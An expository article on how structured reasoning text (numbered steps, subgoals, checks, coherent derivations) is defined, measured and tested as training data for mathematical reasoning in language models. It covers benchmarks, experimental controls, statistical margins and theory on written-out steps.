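# Structured reasoning text as training data for mathematical reasoning in language models

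## How language models learn mathematics from text, and how experiments compare texts

A language model is a computer program trained on very large collections of writing to continue text. In 2021 the best models solved about 7% of a standard set of American school competition problems, while the leading models of 2026 solve nearly all of them. Models changed in many ways over those years, including in the text used to train them. Many developers now use structured reasoning text, which is mathematical writing that leads from a problem to its answer in an organised way, with features such as numbered steps, stated subgoals, checks or a layout like that of program code. They expect a model to learn more mathematics from such text than from the same amount of ordinary mathematical prose.

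It is hard to establish whether they are right, because organised text tends to differ from ordinary prose in other ways too. For instance, it is often longer and may deal with harder problems.

### Predicting the next token

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are short words, pieces of longer words, punctuation marks and small groups of digits. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. For a text of tokens x₁, …, x_T, training reduces the average of −log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}). Each term in this average is larger when the model assigned a lower probability to the actual token.

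To predict "36" in the sentence "One box holds 12 pens, so 3 boxes hold 36 pens," a model has to multiply or remember the product, but it can predict the final "pens" by copying the earlier word. Both tokens count equally in the average loss, as would each token of a heading such as "Step 2" above the sentence. The form of a text is therefore part of what a model learns, and a model could in principle learn the form without much of the mathematics. In *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a survey of about 120 studies, Amjad, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) make the related criticism that next-token prediction favours text that is plausible from one step to the next over derivations that are valid from beginning to end.

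A trained model answers a question by choosing a token, adding it to the text and predicting the next one, so its input includes what it has already written. The text between a problem and its final answer is called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, whether a model wrote it or was trained on it. A long trace, usually thousands of tokens, also includes false starts, checks and changes of approach.

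### The stages of training

Developers rarely publish their training data, but the Allen Institute for AI released the data and the intermediate versions of one family of models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes these models and shows what text a model is trained on and when.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. For Olmo 3 it used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, taken largely from the web. One document might be a physics paper that software has converted from PDF to plain text. Mid-training continues the same next-token prediction on a smaller, more selective collection, which for Olmo 3 was 100 billion tokens with an emphasis on mathematics, code and question answering. A document at this stage might be an algebra problem followed by a page of working. In *PRISM*, Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) gave seven models of 3 to 24 billion parameters about 27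 billion tokens of mid-training, and their scores on mathematics tests rose by 15 to 40 percentage points.

Fine-tuning uses far fewer texts, each one a problem with a worked solution. For *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) paid people to write thousands of them. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and divides them among 16 people. The solution shows every calculation, first getting 8 dozen, then 96 cookies, then 6 per person. When another model writes the solutions, fine-tuning is called distillation, and the model that learns from them is called the student of the teacher model that wrote them. For example, the student models s1.1-7B and OpenThinker-7B learned from traces written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. A distillation text for the cookie problem would be R1's full attempt at it, including any steps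 it revised.

Reinforcement learning needs only the question and the final answer, 6. The model writes its own solutions, and a program checks them. Raschka (2026) explains in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* that a correct final answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, while the intermediate steps earn nothing. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the successful solutions, including their intermediate steps. Researchers choose the problems at this stage but not the reasoning text, so experiments on the form of that text mostly happen in earlier stages.

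### The tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with known answers. Six of them account for most of the results on mathematical training text.

GSM8K, from Cobbe and colleagues, is the easiest of these benchmarks. It has about 8,500 word problems, most of them for training. Each takes two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve them all.

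MATH is much harder. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) presents 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, graded from level 1 to level 5, with 5,000 reserved for testing. The researchers also gave 20 of the problems to each of six university students. One who disliked mathematics solved 8, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18. Many studies now use MATH-500, a selection of 500 MATH problems that comes from the OpenAI paper *Let's Verify Step by Step*.

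Two of the competitions that supplied problems for MATH are also used separately to test models. The American Mathematics Competitions (AMC) are the opening round, and model studies often use 40 problems from the 2023 contests. Students who do well there go on to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). *AIME 2026*, the documentation for one version of the test, describes the exam as 15 problems in three hours, with whole-number answers from 0 to 999. There are two exams a year, for a total of 30 problems. The median student solves four to six of the 15 problems on an exam.

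*OlympiadBench* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest of the six, with 8,476 problems in English and Chinese, 6,142 in mathematics and the rest in physics. The name is a little misleading, since 4,009 of the mathematics problems are at the level of the Chinese college entrance examination. Nearly half of the mathematics problems include images, so a text-only model can attempt only part of the set. The best model of early 2024 solved 21.7% of the mathematics problems that He and colleagues gave it.

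Leading models have since come close to the maximum score on these tests. Artificial Analysis' *MATH-500 Benchmark* page lists 99.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025). The top score on Vals AI's *MATH 500* leaderboard was 96.4% in January 2026, and the top score on its *AIME* leaderboard was 98.13% in April. Vals AI no longer runs either test on new models. Models soon scored high on the 2026 AIME problems too. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) lists scores of 97.7% for Beam, 97.1% for Inkling and 99.2% for GLM 5.2. Developers of the strongest models have largely lost interest in the older tests. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the reports for GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 give no MATH-500 score.

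The tests are still useful for weaker models, which controlled experiments on training text mostly use because each comparison requires training at least two models. In *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1 billion parameters from scratch. It solved 27% of GSM8K, 23% of MATH-500 and 4% of OlympiadBench, which leaves plenty of room for a better text to raise the scores. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) uses GSM8K, MATH-500, AMC and olympiad problems to compare ways of mid-training 8-billion-parameter models.

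A test can also be too hard. In *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026), six models of 7 to 16 billion parameters, including Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, scored 0.0% on two years of AIME. If such a model learned slightly more from one training text than from another, its AIME score would not show the difference.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

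To test whether numbered steps help, a researcher can fine-tune one copy of a model on solutions with numbered steps and another copy on solutions without them, then give both the same test. The result means little unless the two setups match in several other ways.

Experiments that compare training texts need to account for the number of tokens, since more training usually helps whatever the text. In a fixed-budget comparison, every model trains on the same total, so adding one kind of text means removing another. When Zhao and colleagues removed program code from their pretraining collection, for example, they replaced it with proportionally more of everything else. Such an experiment measures the effect of replacing some text with other text. If the model with code does worse at mathematics, code may have done some harm, or it may have taken the place of text that would have helped more.

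The problems should match as well. If the numbered solutions cover more geometry, or harder geometry, the model may improve because of the geometry rather than the numbering. The cleanest design is to use one set of problems and write each solution in two forms. This is feasible for a few thousand fine-tuning examples but much harder in pretraining, where researchers mostly select existing documents. Neither text should contain any of the test problems, or the score will partly reflect memory.

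Length is the difference between texts that most complicates these comparisons. Longer solutions give a model more tokens to learn from, and they also teach it to write longer solutions, which gives it more intermediate results to use before it answers. The mid-training experiments of Runwal and colleagues show that scores and response length can rise together. According to IBM Research's *How an extra training step can unlock AI's reasoning power*, Granite-3.3-8B went from 16.9% to 75.5% on MATH-500 after mid-training, while its average response grew from 120 tokens to 2,254. Longer responses are not enough by themselves, because those of another model, Nemotron-H-8B, became four times as long while its score fell from 66.6% to 61.6%. Still, a comparison in which length varies cannot separate the effect of structure from the effect of length. The documents that Zhao and colleagues selected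 for their structure were about five times as long as the ordinary mathematical texts they used as a reference.

If numbered solutions are longer, a training set of them covers fewer problems than an unnumbered set with the same number of tokens. To match both problems and tokens, a researcher has to trim or pad one version. The alternative is to run the experiment twice, once with the same problems and once with the same number of tokens.

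Finally, the two texts should differ in only one property. Solutions that add numbering, subgoals and a closing check together may well produce a better model, but researchers won't know which addition improved it.

Models being compared also need the same later training. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes a test of a mid-training stage for software engineering, in which Nemotron 3.5 Super received the same fine-tuning with and without that stage. This isolates the effect of the stage, but it does not show that the chosen text was better than some other text, because the model with the extra stage had also read 65.4 billion more tokens.

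### Percentages, points and chance

If a model trained on plain text solves 20 of 100 test problems and one trained on structured text solves 25, the gain is 5 percentage points. The relative gain is 25%, since 5 is a quarter of 20. The same 5-point gain is larger in relative terms when the starting score is lower, so a rise from 80 to 85 is a relative gain of only about 6%.

Research papers report both relative and absolute gains, often with the same percent sign. Hendrycks and colleagues marked a rise on MATH from 5.4% to 6.9% as "+28%", which is the correct relative figure for a gain of 1.5 points. Zhao and colleagues report that structured documents raised performance on OlympiadBench by 47.78%, which is also a relative figure. The models with absolute scores in their appendix solved between 4% and 16% of OlympiadBench after training on the full data, and a 48% gain from scores in that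 range would be roughly two to seven points.

Scores on small tests vary considerably by chance. A year's AIME has 30 problems, each worth 3.3 percentage points, so a 5-point gain is one or two more problems solved. If a model's true success rate is p and the test has n problems, the standard error of its score is about √(p(1−p)/n), and the usual 95% margin of error is about twice that. The margins below assume a success rate of 50% and one attempt at each problem.

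| Test | Problems | One problem is worth | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.02 points | ±1.4 points |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.08 points | ±2.7 points |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 0.2 points | ±4.4 points |
| AMC 2023 | 40 | 2.5 points | ±15 points |
| AIME, one year | 30 | 3.3 points | ±18 points |

Measured scores vary about as much as the formula predicts. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed that determines which tokens a model picks. The standard deviation of the scores ranged from 5 to 15 points, and scores varied most on AIME and AMC. When they re-tested several published improvements to a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the gains on AIME were within the original model's random variation. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) reports that a 70-billion-parameter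 model's score on AIME 2025 varied between 30% and 70% from run to run.

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs. Averaging removes much of the randomness from sampling tokens, but 30 problems still cannot represent all of competition mathematics. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) pools two years of AIME, for 59 problems with four attempts at each. It still reports a margin of error of 13 to 16 points and treats its AIME results as descriptive. Testing two models on the same problems makes the comparison more precise, because a hard problem is hard for both.

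Test settings can affect scores even more than luck does. *Reasoning is topologically simple* (2026) reports that Qwen3-32B solves 9 of 30 AIME problems (30%), while the smaller Qwen3-14B solves 21. Ettinger and colleagues measured Qwen3-32B at 70.9% on AIME 2025. The gap between the two Qwen3-32B scores probably comes from how the model was run, such as how much it could write before it had to answer. Scores from different papers are therefore a poor basis for comparing training texts. The useful evidence comes from experiments that train models on different texts but otherwise train and test them in the same way.

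For structured reasoning text, such experiments have to establish what property people mean when they call a text structured. They also have to test whether training on text with that property improves a model's mathematics when tokens, problems and length are equal, and whether it is enough to choose text by its form alone, without regard to the mathematics in it.

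## What "structured reasoning" can mean

Zhao and colleagues describe their structured documents as texts that typically contain explicit subgoals, symbolic manipulation, derivation steps in a hierarchy, splits into cases, or checks. The "or" matters, because a text can have any one of these without the rest. The same paper also calls Wikipedia structured, on account of its cross-referenced facts. Research papers use the word for at least six properties:

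1. Written steps: the text gives intermediate results between the problem and the answer.
2. Subgoals: the text announces an intermediate result, or a plan, before working towards it.
3. Checking: the text tests a result it has already reached, or drops one approach and tries another.
4. Coherence: each step follows from earlier steps or properly refers to them.
5. Organised appearance: the text has indentation, numbering, headings or dense mathematical symbols.
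6. Organised source: the text belongs to a larger work whose parts refer to one another, as when a textbook proof cites an earlier theorem.

Lists of desirable reasoning habits often mix these. For instance, the four behaviours that Gandhi and colleagues popularized include both setting subgoals and verifying and backtracking.

### One problem in several forms

Zhao and colleagues illustrate their category with a problem in number theory: find all integers n for which n² + n + 1 divides n⁵ + n² + 1. Their sample solution has numbered headings, subgoals, linked steps and a short check all at once. The same mathematics can also appear in texts that have only some of these properties, or none. The shortest is a bare answer:

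> n is −2, −1, 0 or 1.

A prose solution adds the steps:

> Let d = n² + n + 1. Since n³ − 1 = (n − 1)d, n³ and 1 leave the same remainder on division by d. So n⁵ leaves the same remainder as n², and n⁵ + n² + 1 leaves the same remainder as 2n² + 1. Subtracting 2d from this gives −(2n + 1), so d must divide 2n + 1. But 4d = (2n + 1)² + 3, so d also divides 3. Since d is positive, it is 1 or 3, and n is −2, −1, 0 or 1.

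To add subgoals, a writer can leave every calculation alone and insert three announcements:

> First, replace n⁵ by a lower power. [...] Next, find a fixed number that d must divide. [...] Finally, list the values of n for each possible d. [...]

The prose solution has a small gap. It proves that no other integer can work, but not that all four of these do, because a d that divides 3 need not divide 2n + 1. A version with checking closes the gap, and also corrects a slip on the way:

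> [...] so d divides 3. Then d = 3, and n is −2 or 1. Wait, d could also be 1, which adds n = −1 and n = 0. For n = −2 the division is −27 ÷ 3 = −9, and for n = 1 it is 3 ÷ 3 = 1. When d = 1 it always works.

The last version looks the tidiest:

> Step 1. Therefore d divides 3, so d is 1 or 3.
> Step 2. The numbers n³ and 1 leave the same remainder on division by d.
> Step 3. The solutions are n = −2, −1, 0 and 1.
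> Step 4. It follows that d divides 2n + 1.
> Step 5. Note that 4d = (2n + 1)² + 3.

Each statement is true of the problem, but Step 1 depends on Steps 4 and 5, which come later. Some changes of order would be harmless. For example, the identity in Step 5 needs only the definition of d, so it could come first. Of the 120 possible orders of these five steps, three put every step after the ones it depends on.

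None of these passages shows whether its source is organised. In a textbook, the factorisation of n³ − 1 might be a numbered result in an early chapter, which the solution would cite by number. The organisation lies in the link between the two passages, and a model could train on the solution without the cited chapter nearby.

### Where the definitions disagree

Some more difficult texts show that the properties don't always occur together. One is the misordered solution above. Another is a terse proof that a mathematician would accept: "As d divides n³ − 1, it must divide 2n + 1, hence also 4d − (2n + 1)² = 3; so d is 1 or 3, and 2n + 1 is ±1 or ±3, a multiple of d each time." A third is an indented table of the factorisations of n² − 1, n³ − 1 and n⁴ − 1, which contains a formula the solver needs but no reasoning.

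The fourth is a fluent, logically sound solution to the wrong problem. Suppose the writer misreads n⁵ + n² + 1 as n⁵ + n + 1. The same first steps now reduce the expression to n² + n + 1, which is d itself, so the writer concludes that every integer works. A check with n = 2 seems to confirm this, since 35 ÷ 7 = 5.

| Text | Written steps | Subgoals | Checking | Coherence | Organised appearance |
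|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered steps in the wrong order | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Terse proof in one sentence | few | no | no | yes | no |
| Indented table of factorisations | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Fluent solution to the wrong problem | yes | possibly | yes | yes | possibly |

A dataset selected for looking structured would include tables and solutions with misordered steps, but leave out terse proofs. One selected for coherence would include the proofs and leave out the tables and misordered steps, though it might still include a coherent solution to the wrong problem. If training on each dataset improved a model's mathematics, the two results would support different claims about structure.

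A trace can be judged well structured, without defining structure, by whether it helps another model solve the problem. *Reasoning that Travels* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave models growing portions of another model's trace for the same problem. When the receiving model had to answer AIME problems immediately, 94.5% of its first correct answers came only after the trace had stated the answer, so the bare answer would do very well on such a test. When the receiving model could continue reasoning, 88% of first correct answers came before the trace had stated the answer, so the partial reasoning seemed to help.

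### Counting features

Researchers working with millions of documents need measures that are quick to compute, and the quickest ones count visible features. Zhao and colleagues counted such features in the documents they had selected as structured. The indentation ratio was 0.545, compared with 0.0006 in their reference texts, while the average number of derivation steps was only slightly higher, at 4.4 compared with 3.4. Because the selected documents were much longer, they had about a quarter as many derivation steps for their length as the reference texts. By these counts, the selected documents differed far more in appearance than in how much derivation they contained.

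A word-based classifier learns from examples of two kinds of text, giving each word or short fragment a weight for how strongly it indicates one kind over the other. It scores a new document by, in effect, averaging these weights. This takes very little computation, but the average hardly depends on sentence order, so the misordered solution would score almost the same as a properly ordered one. The classifier that Zhao and colleagues trained on program code had high precision, and its false positives were mostly bulleted lists, pseudocode layouts and Markdown tables.

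Researchers usually measure checking with a list of keywords. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) uses 17 expressions, including "wait", "recheck" and "think again", and counts any response that contains one as a case of self-reflection. "Wait" made up about 97% of the cases in DeepSeek-R1's outputs, so the list mostly measured the use of one word.

Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, show that how often a model writes "wait" can be a poor guide to its ability. They studied 18 models trained with reinforcement learning directly from base models that hardly ever wrote the word. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 points, yet 17 of the 18 still used "wait" less than once in 20,000 tokens. One of them, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, went from 10.8% to 91.4% and wrote it four times in 2.4 million tokens. The models did not replace it with other common openers such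 as "hmm" and "let me check".

Other papers defend fixed lists of reflection words. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) reports that the most frequent reflection words in three other reasoning models, including one for finance, overlap strongly with its own list. This is good evidence that models use similar words when they express doubt explicitly. It does not show that the words appear in every text that contains checks, or only in those texts. The lists for all three models include "but", which appears in the prose solution above ("But 4d = ...") without marking any reconsideration. Deleting "Wait" from the version with checking would reduce the count of that word to zero but leave the check intact. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) describes both kinds of error in its own keyword list.

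Keyword counts can also fall when another kind of structure increases. *Decoupled Physical Modeling and Execution for Physics Reasoning* (2026) fine-tuned a model to describe the physical system before calculating. The fine-tuned model used fewer reflection words than the original. On a problem about two buckets hanging from a pulley, both models found the correct speed of 4.43 m/s. The paper suggests that explicit modelling reduces the need for self-correction, but the model may also have just learned a different way of writing.

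Kou and colleagues devised a better test of what a word like "wait" signals. They take the first few correct steps of a solution, make a copy with one arithmetic error, and let a model continue both. A hit is a revision word within two sentences of the error, and a false alarm is a revision word in the correct copy. The test then computes

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. If a model raises the alarm after 50% of errors and after 16% of correct passages, d′ is about 1. If it writes "wait" equally often in both, d′ is 0, however often that is. The test applies to models, though, and cannot directly rate a document that somebody else wrote.

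### Labels from another model

A language model can label each sentence by its role in context. One widely used set of labels comes from the mathematics educator Alan Schoenfeld, who studied recordings of students thinking aloud as they solved unfamiliar problems. *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied seven labels to DeepSeek-R1's solutions: read, analyse, plan, implement, explore, verify and monitor. A sentence that announces the next step is labelled "plan", and one that carries it out is labelled "implement". "But wait, hold on" is labelled "monitor". These labels distinguish stated subgoals from checks, which a list of reflection words cannot do.

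Human annotators labelled 3,087 sentences from 38 problems. With a detailed guidebook and some examples, GPT-4.1 chose the same label for 80.5% of the sentences in a test portion. It overused the verification label, applying it to about 28% of the sentences, compared with about 20% for the humans. Most of the excess was sentences that the humans had labelled as analysis or calculation. These are easy to confuse with verification because a calculation such as "−27 ÷ 3 = −9" is a check only if it comes at the right place in the solution.

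In *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2025) added a label for the final answer and used GPT-5 to label 410,991 sentences by 15 models. GPT-5 had agreed with humans on 86% of 7,067 sentences. DeepSeek-R1 used 9.2% of its tokens for exploring and 10.2% for verifying, compared with 0.9% and 3.4% for Qwen-2.5-32B, which is not a reasoning model. Labelling errors could easily account for a difference of a point or two between models, but probably not for a tenfold difference in exploration.

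The result depends on the definition in the guidebook. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) uses a stricter rule and counts a step as reflective only if it explicitly refers to the model's own reasoning and monitors, evaluates or revises it. Substituting n = −2 into the original expressions would be verification under Schoenfeld's labels but probably not reflection under this rule. A model used as a judge can also misclassify long answers, according to *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, and Kou and colleagues found that a judge's labels could show the opposite trends from human labels.

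Even perfect labels would describe only the function of each sentence. "Therefore d divides 3" would get the same label whether or not its premises had already appeared, and a solution to the wrong problem can still contain reasonable amounts of planning, calculation and verification.

### Trees and graphs

Other methods record how the parts of a trace connect. *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) turns a long trace into a tree. A language model condenses the trace into a sketch of its main steps. The method then cuts the full trace into "thoughts" at expressions such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". The model matches each thought to steps in the sketch and labels it as continuing, exploring, backtracking or verifying. A thought that moves to a later step extends the current branch, while any other thought starts a new branch further up. In the divisibility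 problem, "Wait, d could also be 1" would branch off from the point where the solver knew that d divides 3.

Jiang and colleagues tested whether the shape of a tree predicts a correct answer. They used equal numbers of correct and incorrect responses, so guessing would be right half the time. For a 32-billion-parameter model on MATH, a classifier that knew only the length of each response was right 74.1% of the time, and one that used the tree was right 80.8% of the time. The tree therefore holds some information that length does not. Part of this may reflect the difficulty of the problem, since a hard problem can lead to both more branches and more errors. *Playing Psychic* (2026) also uses the depth and branching of trees to predict correctness, but on coding tasks. A weakness of Jiang and colleagues' method is its cutting rule, which may treat a trace as a single thought if it changes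 course without a cue word.

A tree shows where a solver went next, but coherence is about which earlier results a step needs. Zhang, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2025), in *DAG-Math*, define this with a directed acyclic graph, a set of points joined by arrows that never lead back to where they started. Each point is a conclusion, and arrows lead to it from its parents, the conclusions or facts in the problem that it uses. After steps v₁, …, v_{t−1}, the next step v is admissible only if

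pa(v) ⊆ {v₁, …, v_{t−1}},

where pa(v) is the set of its parents. "d divides 3" has two parents, "d divides 2n + 1" and "4d = (2n + 1)² + 3", so it cannot come first. The facts in the problem are points too, and that is where a misreading would show up.

Zhang and colleagues also call a solution logically closed if every conclusion except the final one is used by a later step. A long trace with an abandoned approach fails this standard, even if the model later corrects the error. They therefore apply it only to the model's final solution and not to the exploration before it. Checking and coherence can thus conflict, because a false start may be good training material for recovering from mistakes but make the graph less coherent. There is also no unique way to divide a text into steps, so two annotators may draw different graphs for the same proof.

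Extracting such a graph automatically takes several stages. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models*, do it for traces about logic puzzles on a grid:

1. Software divides the trace into sentences and groups them into chunks.
2. Two extractors look for claims in each chunk, such as "the cell in row 3, column 4 is 9". One uses fixed patterns, with a language model filling in missing details. The other is a language model working without patterns.
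3. The procedure merges their lists and removes exact duplicates. A language model compares the claims with the surrounding text, in batches of 200, and discards any that the text does not support.
4. The remaining claims get identifiers in the order of their appearance.
5. For each claim, a language model reads the trace only up to that point, along with the earlier claims. It names one rule that derives the claim from earlier ones, or reports none, in which case the claim counts as simply stated. If a premise is missing, a placeholder marks the gap. A repeated claim gets an arrow from its previous occurrence.
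6. A program compares each claim it can verify with the puzzle's clues and solution.

For the misordered divisibility solution, the fifth stage should produce placeholders under "d divides 3", because neither premise has appeared yet.

From the graph, Berdoz and colleagues compute how concentrated the reasoning is. They start equal amounts of flow at every claim without premises and divide it equally among the outgoing arrows. If H is the entropy of the flow, which is higher when it spreads more evenly over the claims, the score is

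η = (log |V| − H) / (log |V| − log |C*|),

where |V| is the number of claims in the graph and |C*| the number needed to state the solution. Values near 1 mean that most of the flow passes through a few claims. Over 85 solved puzzles, η had almost no correlation with the length of the trace (r = −0.05) and a moderate one with the share of correct claims (r = 0.33), so it measures something that a token count does not.

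The arrows are the least reliable part. The researchers checked 200 by hand and found 75.5% of the rule applications fully correct. Most of the errors were missing premises. Extracting claims repeatedly from the same trace also gave somewhat different sets, with an average overlap of 79% to 98% depending on the model that wrote the trace. Each type of puzzle needs its own list of claims and rules, and a puzzle has a known solution to check them against. Berdoz and colleagues suggest extending the method to mathematics by verifying equations symbolically. Algebra software can confirm that 4d = (2n + 1)² + 3, but someone still has to check whether the next line uses that equation.

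An organised source also contains links, which are easier to find because the author has marked them. When cleaning mathematical documents, Zhao and colleagues check that the text refers to its labelled equations and that theorems nest properly. Such checks can detect a broken reference, but not whether the cited theorem supports the step.

### Template and content

*Parrot Mind* (Yang, Meng and colleagues, 2023) divides a solution differently, into template tokens, which are nearly the same in every solution to a certain type of problem, and content tokens, which vary from one problem to the next. In "One box holds 12 pens, so 3 boxes hold 36 pens", the numbers and the pens are content and most of the rest is template. Changing the content should not affect the template tokens that follow, but the definition does not require the reverse. A model that has learned a template can then solve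 new problems of that type by filling in the content, without having seen every combination of words and numbers.

To measure the division between template and content, Yang and colleagues used a task in which a model joins the last letters of several words. They swapped other words and letters into the same solution, gave the variants to a model, and measured how much its predictions varied at each position. Predictions should vary little where a template token comes next and more where a content token does. The difference in variation averaged 0.15 for the smallest GPT-2 model and 0.82 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, which was also the most accurate of the nine models at reasoning. Larger models are better at most things, so this correlation is weak evidence that distinguishing template from content improves reasoning. In a more direct experiment, they replaced the content of training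 problems about chickens and rabbits while fine-tuning a smaller Llama 2 model. The model became more accurate than when they substituted random synonyms or replaced nothing, although the experiment covered only one type of problem.

A template can include a solution's method as well as its layout. The heading "Step 2" recurs across solutions, and so does the idea of using n³ to reduce a higher power, so both can be template tokens. A model that has learned to predict the template may have learned the method, the layout or both.

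The boundary between template and content is also hard to fix. Yang and colleagues discuss a word problem about Melanie's age in some years' time. Her name and the numbers are content, but "current age" and "in ... years" have to be part of the template because they determine that the solver should add. That template fits only problems about current ages, so the researchers nest smaller templates for particular phrases inside a general one for writing and solving an equation. Whether a word is part of the template then depends on the level of nesting.

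Numbers can have the same double role. In the divisibility problem, replacing n⁵ with n⁸ doesn't change the argument or the answer, because n⁸ also has the same remainder as n². But replacing n⁵ with n⁴ makes the remainder zero, so every integer becomes a solution and the original argument no longer works. Swapping exponents to test for a template would therefore give different results depending on the exponent chosen.

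## Written-out steps compared with answers alone

The simplest kind of structure is written-out steps. A model can train on the cookie problem followed by just "6", or followed by 8 dozen, 96 cookies and 6 per person. The second text should teach more for two reasons. Written steps let a model do a longer calculation before it answers, and they make the rule behind the answer easier to find during training. Researchers have proved versions of both claims, mostly for small artificial tasks. On some other artificial tasks, written steps make a model worse.

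### Longer calculations

Current language models are transformers, networks that pass their input through a fixed number of layers to predict each token. A layer does many operations at once, but each operation can use only results from earlier layers. A model with 30 layers can therefore do only a limited number of operations in a row before it has to output a token, however long the problem is. If that token records an intermediate result, the model can read it back and continue the calculation from the first layer.

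Some tasks seem to require many operations in a row. Suppose five cups stand in a line with a ball under one of them, and each instruction in a long list rearranges all five. The obvious way to find the ball is to write down the arrangement after every instruction. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, trained small transformers on a mathematical version of this task. Without written steps, the models mostly scored about 20%, no better than guessing among five positions. With the arrangement written after every instruction, even models with few layers solved it.

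To test whether the steps helped only by giving the models more labels, the researchers trained other models to predict every partial arrangement without reading their predictions back. These models had the same labels but no extra serial computation, and they did not solve the cup task well, so the benefit on that task came from reading back earlier results. Models trained this way did better at adding numbers modulo 7, which a network can do largely in parallel.

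The theorem behind this experiment compares transformers with Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. If circuits with T(n) gates solve a problem on inputs of length n, where T is a polynomial, then a transformer with a constant number of layers can solve it by writing on the order of T(n) steps. In the proof, each written token records the output of one gate, and the next pass looks up the outputs that the next gate needs. Without steps, the same kind of transformer can compute only what constant-depth circuits can, and the same limit holds when the number of steps is proportional to log n.

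The theorem assumes that the network stores each number with a fixed number of digits, and it allows a different network for each input length. For networks with higher precision, the claim that the cup task needs written steps also depends on a standard assumption in complexity theory. More importantly for training data, the theorem proves that suitable parameters exist but does not show that training will find them.

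A related theorem applies to any transformer after training. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a model's steps are replaced with text that doesn't depend on them, such as a row of dots, the model can do no better than the best constant-depth circuit. The dots contain no intermediate results, so the model might as well have received them with the question and processed everything in one pass. On MATH-500 and AIME, deleting the reasoning traces of open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters lowered their accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points. Part of that drop may be because these models had learned to reason in writing and had little training in answering without it.

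In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) found two difficult algorithmic tasks that transformers could solve with dots before the answer but not when answering immediately. The extra tokens let a network do more computation in parallel, though not a longer series of operations. However, the models learned to use the dots only with specific, dense supervision, so a developer could not expect the same benefit from adding dots to ordinary solutions.

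### Finding a hidden rule

The second reason for writing steps is easiest to see with parity. A model receives 20 bits, and the answer is 1 if an odd number of ones appear in four particular positions and 0 otherwise. Nobody tells the model which positions count. Suppose that they are 3, 8, 11 and 17. The same training example with and without steps is:

> Answer only: 01100 10011 10100 11010 → 1
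>
> With steps: 01100 10011 10100 11010 → 1, 0, 1

The first step is the parity of positions 3 and 8, the second is the parity of positions 11 and 17, and the last combines the two results.

There are 4,845 ways to choose four positions from 20. With steps, the model has to find one pair at a time, from 190 possible pairs in the first step, 210 in the second, because the first result is now also available, and 231 in the third. The gap grows quickly with size. For 32 hidden positions among 64, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ possible sets, but only 31 steps, each with at most 4,371 possible pairs.

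The answers alone contain enough information to identify the positions. Each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong sets, so after 20 examples there is less than a 1% chance that any wrong set still fits. A program that checked all 4,845 sets would find the right one immediately. Training a neural network instead makes small changes to the parameters in the direction that reduces the error, which is computed from the gradient. For parity, the gradient gives almost no indication of which positions are correct, because a set with three of the four correct positions agrees with the answer exactly half the time, the same as a set with none.

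Writing the bits and answers as +1 and −1, so that parity becomes a product, makes this precise. Any two different parity rules then have zero correlation over random inputs. If there are N equally likely rules, the variance of the gradient across them is at most

G² / N,

where G² bounds the average squared size of the gradient of the model's own output. With a very large N, the gradient is nearly the same whichever rule is correct, and a little numerical noise can hide the difference. Written steps replace one choice among N sets with several choices among a few hundred or a few thousand pairs.

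### What the theorems assume

*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) gave the first proof that written-out steps can make an otherwise unlearnable task learnable for a neural network. The task was to compute the parity of half the input bits. The number of training updates needed grows polynomially with the number of bits when steps are included, and exponentially when they are not. The polynomial result is for a simple, very wide recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, and the exponential result is for gradient descent on the full data. In an experiment, a transformer the size of BERT-base, an early language model, learned the 32-bit task easily with steps but had not learned it after 2 million updates without them.

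They also prove, more generally, that the network can learn any function computable in polynomial time if it is given a label for every gate of a suitable circuit. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some of these functions cannot be learned from answers alone by any efficient algorithm. In practice, the labels are difficult to supply because somebody has to know the circuit to write them.

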